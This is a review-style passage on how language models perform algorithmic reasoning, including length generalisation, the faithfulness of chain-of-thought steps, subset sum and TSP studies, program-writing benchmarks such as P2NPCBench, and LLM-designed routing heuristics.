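| Counting upwards | 100% | 66% | 44.3% | 37.7% |

*Attend or Perish* concludes that the model seemed to execute the right algorithm on inputs of familiar length but failed to apply the same attention pattern to longer ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because attention can spread over more tokens in a longer input, so the share on the needed tokens may fall even if the model still finds them. Comparing right and wrong answers at the new lengths is a better test. In string reversal, the needed tokens received 4.6% of the attention when the model was right and 2.4% when it was wrong. But length could also explain this difference,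 since the longest strings could be both the hardest and the ones on which attention spreads most.

The claim about familiar inputs is also uncertain, because most of the attention on those inputs still went to tokens that the algorithm does not need. *Attend or Perish* acknowledges that this may be harmless if those tokens hardly affect the result. The study only measured attention, whereas swapping the model's internal activity between inputs would show which tokens it uses. The study's clearest success is on tracking stored bits, where a model trained on sequences of 10 commands remained 99% accurate on sequences of 11 to 100.

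### Computation without written steps

Large models can carry out short chains of steps before they write anything. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku activates a representation of Texas and then uses it to reach Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this representation with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. It similarly computes (4 + 5) × 3 by working out 9 internally before it answers 27.

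Newer models seem to write out fewer of the simple steps. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compared the reasoning of several leading models and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works out elementary steps internally and writes only the crucial ones. A short chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model skipped a calculation. But there are limits to what a model can work out internally. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.2 did no better than guessing on the pair-matching task that Tomlinson and colleagues used.

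Measuring how many steps a model can take internally requires a task with no shortcuts. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses star-shaped maps, on which several paths of equal length lead out from a centre. The model is given the end of one path and must name the first point on the way there from the centre. All the paths look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the connections, and longer paths take more steps to trace. The training data contain only the final answers, not the intermediate steps.

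### Whether written steps show the method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the schoolbook method, but the researchers found a different method inside the network. The model had probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, separately from learning to add.

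That explanation came after the answer, so it could not have affected the answer. To test whether a chain of thought does, researchers usually change a written step and let the model continue. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the original step adds 3 apples to 5 to get 8, and the altered step adds 7 to 5 to get 12. The model may continue with 12, point out the mistake, or continue with 8 without comment. Continuing with 12 shows that it used the written step. Continuing with 8 suggests that it got the number elsewhere, perhaps by recalculating it from the question.

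Editing the text can exaggerate how much a model depends on its written steps. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) instead changed the internal activity at a step the model had written, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of steps passed this test, while 88.2% passed the text-editing version. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, only 54.8% passed, and the rate fell from 68% on problems with two steps to 30% on those with six. Written steps can therefore be a less reliable guide to one model's method than to another's, even within the same family.

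This matters for subset sum because written work often looks like a complete search. For the list that o1-mini solved in Qi and colleagues' test, a model might write that 7679 + 4331 = 12010, which leaves 6294 to reach the target of 18304. If a researcher changed 12010 to 12110 in that text, a model that relied on the text would next look for numbers that add up to 6194. A model that still chose 4301 and 1993, which add up to 6294, would have found them some other way. This test can still miss computation that the text does not show, as the experiment with rows of dots demonstrated.

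### Path finding, the TSP and subset sum

No published study seems to have traced how a large language model solves subset sum or the TSP. The closest results come from small models and specialised networks.

Small transformers can learn real search procedures. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that training sometimes produces a model that can solve almost any path-finding problem of the sizes it accepts. Its layers repeatedly merge shorter paths into longer ones, so the distance covered can grow exponentially with the number of layers. *Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that transformers trained on shortest paths instead choose connections by a learned measure of distance, which resembles the rule that Tong and colleagues proposed for their grid maps. Models trained on similar tasks can evidently learn different procedures, so a circuit found in one model may not exist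 in another.

*MINAR* (2026) traced a neural network designed for graphs and found a circuit that matches Bellman–Ford, a standard shortest-path algorithm that repeatedly updates the best known distance to each point. Unlike the travelling salesman problem, the shortest-path problem does not require a route through every point.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025) looked inside a specialised transformer trained on maps of 100 cities. They found signals for cities on the outer edge of the map, for dense clusters, and for lines that divide the map into regions. The edge signals could be useful because the shortest tour on a flat map always visits the outermost cities in their order around the edge. The study did not test whether changing these signals changed the tour, so it is unclear whether the network uses them.

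The evidence from language models is less direct. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero, 2025) probed five models on instances of four optimisation problems. The probes recovered information about an instance that the models often failed to output when prompted for it. They also predicted the best solver for an instance about as accurately as standard hand-made measurements. A model can therefore represent useful facts about an instance without having a procedure for solving it.

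Large models have circuits for addition, which is one component of solving subset sum. The circles in these models also resemble the one that Sanford and colleagues used to match pairs of numbers with attention. But the models' circles repeat at intervals such as 10 and 100, rather than at an interval chosen for the problem. Nobody has shown that a model uses its circles to find numbers that add up to a target.

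A bag of heuristics is also less likely to be enough for subset sum than for addition. The rough size and last digit of a sum can determine it, but similar facts about a target only narrow down the possible subsets. To reach 26 from 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21, for example, a subset must contain an even count of odd numbers. That rules out half of the 32 subsets, but 14 of the remaining 16 are wrong. The model also has to keep track of which subsets it has tried and choose what to try next, and the circuits found for addition are not evidence that it can do either.

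## Tests in which the model writes a program

A model that writes a program no longer has to carry out the steps itself. These four lines of Python decide whether any subset of a list reaches the target:

```python
sums = {0}
for number in numbers:
    sums = sums | {s + number for s in sums}
print(target in sums)
```

The program fills in the subset-sum table one row at a time and stores the current row in `sums`. A computer runs it without adding wrongly or skipping steps, whether the list has five numbers or five thousand, so those errors no longer explain failures on long lists. The program can still run out of time or memory when few subsets share a sum.

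Success on a large instance is therefore evidence only that the model chose a suitable algorithm and coded it correctly. The model may have chosen the algorithm from memory, since many textbooks and websites print some version of this program. To test anything beyond recall, researchers have to disguise the problem or set one with no ready-made solution. When Duchnowski and colleagues presented the TSP as a story, GPT-4o's solver programs failed much more often.

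### Finding a rule from examples

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared training a network on examples with prompting a model to write a program that fits them. In one task, each example is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and its label depends on whether the number of 1s at ten fixed positions is even or odd. The learner has to identify those ten positions from about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets.

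In the program-writing method, the model sees 100 labelled strings and writes a short Python function to reproduce the labels. It makes up to five attempts. A separate program runs each function on another 100 labelled strings and keeps the most accurate one. The table gives accuracy on new strings of length 100, where guessing gives 50%. "With tools" means GPT-5 could run code while answering.

| Method | All positions count | First half counts | 3 random positions | 10 random positions |
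|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small models, trained or fine-tuned | 49–52% | 49–51% | 50–54% | 50–51% |
| GPT-5 predicts each label, with tools | 99% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-5 writes programs, no tools | 100% | 51.1% | 50.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 writes programs, with tools | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The trained models had only one to two billion parameters, so they differ from GPT-5 in size as well as method. A lack of examples doesn't fully explain their failure, because an even smaller model trained on 100,000 strings still scored only 50.7% with ten random positions. The task is particularly hard for gradual training because a rule that uses only nine of the ten correct positions predicts the labels no better than chance, which leaves no partial success to build on.

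GPT-5 depended heavily on running code. Without tools, it found the rule only when every position counted and no search was needed. In the ten-position task, the learner must choose columns of the data that add up to the column of labels, which is a kind of subset sum in which 1 + 1 counts as 0. This version can be solved quickly by the schoolbook method of eliminating unknowns from simultaneous equations, and a reasoning trace that Singhal and colleagues published shows GPT-5 using it. With 100 equations in 100 unknowns, elimination takes up to about a million single-digit operations, while the model's output limit was 20,000 tokens. GPT-5 therefore chose the method, and the computer did most of the calculation needed to find the positions.

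In these comparisons, the examples were as long as the test strings. A separate experiment used examples of length 10 and test strings of length up to 100. The trained models fell to about 50% accuracy, while GPT-5's programs for three random positions and for spotting a fixed pattern were correct at every length. A correct program for these tasks does not depend on the length of the string, so it also works on longer strings.

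Less familiar rules were harder to find. With tools, GPT-5 learned to recognise 100-digit prime numbers perfectly. When the label depended on whether the number plus 47 was prime, accuracy fell to 80.6%, although the correct program only has to add 47 before running the same test. By a rough estimate, a program could score about 80% by ruling out sums divisible by a small prime, so GPT-5 may have found only part of the rule. It did no better than guessing when the label came from SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Python can compute that label in a line or two, but the examples contain no clue that SHA-256 was used.

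The method therefore works only if the model is reasonably likely to think of the right program. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of five succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^5,$$

which is 97% when *p* is 0.5 but only 5% when *p* is 0.01.

### Hard problems and their easy twins

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of algorithm with a benchmark, P2NPCBench, that pairs each of 12 NP-complete problems with one that has a polynomial-time algorithm. The two problems in a pair share a setting and differ in one structural detail. The table gives the average share of problem statements that 12 models solved.

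| NP-complete version | Solved | Polynomial-time twin | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour a network with three colours | 40.0% | with two colours | 74.7% |
| Satisfy three-part conditions (3-SAT) | 45.5% | two-part conditions | 70.8% |
| Match items from three groups | 64.4% | from two groups | 69.6% |
| Find a set of points that are all connected, or all unconnected | 51.3% | when the points are intervals on a line | 84.3% |
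| Connect selected points at least cost | 32.8% | connect all points | 68.3% |
| Schedule jobs that visit machines in different orders | 28.6% | two machines, same order | 73.6% |
| Cover every item exactly once with sets of three | 21.0% | with pairs | 62.2% |
| Put the points of a network in a row with short connections | 20.1% | when the network is a tree | 45.5% |
| Send several goods through a network | 33.7% | one good | 54.3% |
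| Colour the connections of a network with three per point | 24.2% | when the points form two groups | 26.7% |
| Separate three or more points by cutting connections | 25.9% | two points | 56.9% |
| Schedule tasks that depend on one another on several machines | 36.8% | one machine | 78.6% |

Neither subset sum nor the TSP is among the families. Exact cover, in the seventh row, is probably the closest to subset sum, because both require a selection that adds up exactly.

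To remove textbook cues, Sayeedi and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each problem repeatedly while four other models tried to solve each version. After each round, another model identified what had helped the models that succeeded, and Gemini disguised that feature in the next version. The process stopped when all four models failed or after ten rounds. Automatic checks rejected rewrites that named the problem or changed the answers to the examples. People then checked 480 statements and removed 20 that had changed the task or contained an error. If the roughly 1,650 unchecked statements are faulty at the same rate, about 70 of them have such problems.

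Each of the 12 models wrote one Python program per statement, and the program had to pass every test. On average, the models solved 35.4% of the NP-complete statements and 63.8% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, solving 68.4% of the NP-complete statements and 94.4% of the others. Qwen3.8-27B had one of the largest gaps between the two, at 21.2% and 75.5%. Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that current models often recognise familiar problems instead of reasoning about their structure.

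The difference between the two classes is weak evidence for this conclusion, because a programmer who recognised every problem correctly would also do worse on the NP-complete problems. In one failed answer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a correct exact algorithm for arranging the points of a network in a row but did not adapt it to the size of the input. Its table had an entry for every set of points, about 10¹⁵ for 50 points, so the program ran out of memory. The Held–Karp algorithm for the travelling salesman problem would fail on 50 cities for the same reason.

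Raising the time limit from one second to ten increased average success on the NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Sayeedi and colleagues infer that most failures came from wrong or broken programs. But if a program's running time doubles with each point added to the input, ten times as much time lets it handle only about three more points. Correct programs with exponential running time would therefore also produce a small gain.

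The breakdown of failures is more informative. Multiplying each type's share of failures by the overall failure rate gives its share of all tests:

| Outcome | NP-complete tests | Polynomial-time tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 20% | 18% |
| Crash | 27% | 9% |
| Too slow | 14% | 11% |

Crashes account for about three quarters of the difference between the two classes. Nearly half of the crashes on NP-complete problems were syntax or indentation errors, typically because the program was cut off or contained prose. These errors do not show whether the model chose the right algorithm. Harder problems may cause them indirectly, if the model reasons for longer and reaches its output limit before finishing the code. The crash figure for NP-complete problems is an estimate from 300 programs that Sayeedi and colleagues reran. The shares count tests, not statements, which gives extra weight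 to programs that fail every test because they cannot run.

### What the rewriting changed

Comparing results on the original problem statements with results on their final rewrites is a better test of recall, because the underlying problem stays the same. Average success fell from 61.4% to 41.9% on the NP-complete problems (19.5 points) and from 86.0% to 56.4% on the polynomial-time problems (29.6 points). The odds of success fell by a factor of about two for the NP-complete problems and nearly five for the polynomial-time ones, so the different starting levels do not explain the larger loss. Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that familiar wording caused part of the original difference between the classes. This is plausible, since a model that recognises a polynomial-time problem can often recall a complete standard algorithm for it.

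However, besides removing cues, Gemini was instructed to make easy problems look as if they needed complex algorithms, make hard ones seem to have a shortcut, and state limits indirectly. The rewriting also continued until models failed, which favoured misleading or easily misread statements. Polynomial-time problems went through 6.6 rounds on average, compared with 5.0 for NP-complete ones, so they had more chances to accumulate such difficulties. About a quarter of the crashes on NP-complete problems came from misreading the input format, a mistake that a disguised format makes more likely.

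The 12 tested models did not include the four that guided the rewriting, so the losses are not just chance failures by those four. But the two groups include close relatives, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A useful control would be to test the models on rewrites of similar length that Gemini produced without trying to make models fail. If accuracy fell as much on those, the most likely cause would be dependence on textbook wording.

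Subset sum would allow a similar test without any misleading text. With forty numbers up to 1,000, the four-line program is enough. With forty numbers up to 10¹², the program needs the shortcut of splitting the list in half. The two problem statements would differ only in the limit, and a model that always wrote the best-known program, the four-line one, would fail the second.

### Routing heuristics written by models

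Researchers also use language models to write TSP heuristics that run on maps the model has never processed. The model writes many versions of a function, a program scores each on sample maps, and the best versions go into later prompts.

*LLM-Driven Joint Evolution of Coupled Heuristics Components for Routing Optimization* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to guided local search, a method Voudouris and Tsang published in 1999. Guided local search improves a tour by 2-opt exchanges and by moving single cities. When no such change shortens the tour, it temporarily treats some of the tour's roads as longer than they are, so that the search tries others instead. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote two functions for this method, one that selects the next city when building the starting tour and one that sets how much to lengthen each road.

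The system selected functions by their results on five random maps at a time, each with 100 evenly scattered cities. A run produced 410 candidates and took about 34 minutes. Wei and colleagues then tested the best pair of functions on 29 TSPLIB maps with 51 to 200 cities.

| Program | Average gap on TSPLIB |
|---|---|
| Guided local search | 1.119% |
| with the researchers' fixed additions | 0.140% |
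| with the two model-written functions as well | 0.017% |

People therefore supplied the search method, the additions that produced about 89% of the improvement, and the process that selected the functions. GPT-4o-mini's functions removed most of the small gap that remained. On random maps of 100 cities, they reduced the gap from 0.140% to 0.070%, but the program took 5.5 seconds per map instead of 2.0. Some of the improvement may come from the additional computation, and a comparison with equal running times would test this.

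The complete program did at least as well on the TSPLIB maps as on random ones, which have different layouts and sizes. Its gap was far smaller than the 2.7% that Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuned model averaged on five TSPLIB maps when it wrote the tours itself. Much of this generalisation comes from the local search, which can improve a tour of any size.

A program can run exactly as written and still use a heuristic that works poorly on new maps. A function from an earlier system, EoH (Evolution of Heuristics), had a gap of 0.147% on random maps of 100 cities but 3.407% on TSPLIB. A function can be tuned too closely to its sample maps. For example, it may contain a constant that works when all distances are below 2 but not when they are in the hundreds.

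In Wei and colleagues' program, the function that lengthens roads mattered most. Replacing it with one from EoH raised the average gap to 0.611%, while replacing the function that builds the starting tour raised it only to 0.030%.

### Training a model to write heuristics

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Model for Automated Algorithm Design*, tested whether skill at writing heuristics for one problem carries over to another. They collected about 60,000 different programs from earlier searches for vehicle-routing heuristics. They then made 2,000 pairs from these, each with a better and a worse program, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer the better ones. The training problems had 50 customers.

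They then used the tuned model in new searches, for vehicle routing with 100 customers and the TSP with 50 cities. Each search used either EoH or FunSearch, another search method, and tested up to 2,000 programs. The table gives the gap of the best heuristic found, averaged over three searches.

| Problem | Search method | Original model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing, 100 customers | FunSearch | 26.3% | 24.1% |
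| Vehicle routing, 100 customers | EoH | 26.9% | 23.3% |
| TSP, 50 cities | FunSearch | 15.5% | 11.9% |
| TSP, 50 cities | EoH | 10.9% | 10.3% |

The tuned model did better each time, but with only three searches per result, the small difference in the last row could easily be chance. Every search developed new programs for its own task, so these results show how well the model writes heuristics, not how well a fixed heuristic performs on new problems. People again supplied much of the system, including the search method, a starting heuristic, and a framework that builds each route one stop at a time. The model wrote only the rule for choosing the next stop.

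The best rules had a gap of 10% to 12%, about half that of nearest neighbour on random maps, so they were more than copies of that heuristic. This gap is still much larger than that of guided local search, which keeps improving a tour after building it.

### New heuristics or recombined ones

Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for a rule "different from the literature", but they did not check whether the results were new by comparing them with published heuristics. They describe the best TSP functions as combining information about the structure of the map with random factors. Routing heuristics commonly use both, so the functions look more like a new combination than a new principle.

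In *HeurAgenix*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that EoH, FunSearch and a similar system, ReEvo, place the model's heuristic inside an existing solver. Their own system does not use such a solver, but it starts from a known heuristic. A program changes some of the heuristic's choices at random and, if the solution improves, identifies the change that helped most. A language model then explains why that choice was better and revises the heuristic.

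Recombination can still be useful, as the smaller gaps on TSPLIB show, and it requires more than copying a stored program. To measure what the language model contributes, researchers could keep the search method fixed and replace the model with random edits to the same functions. They could also search for heuristics for a less common goal, such as finding the longest round trip, where the model has fewer published examples to draw on.
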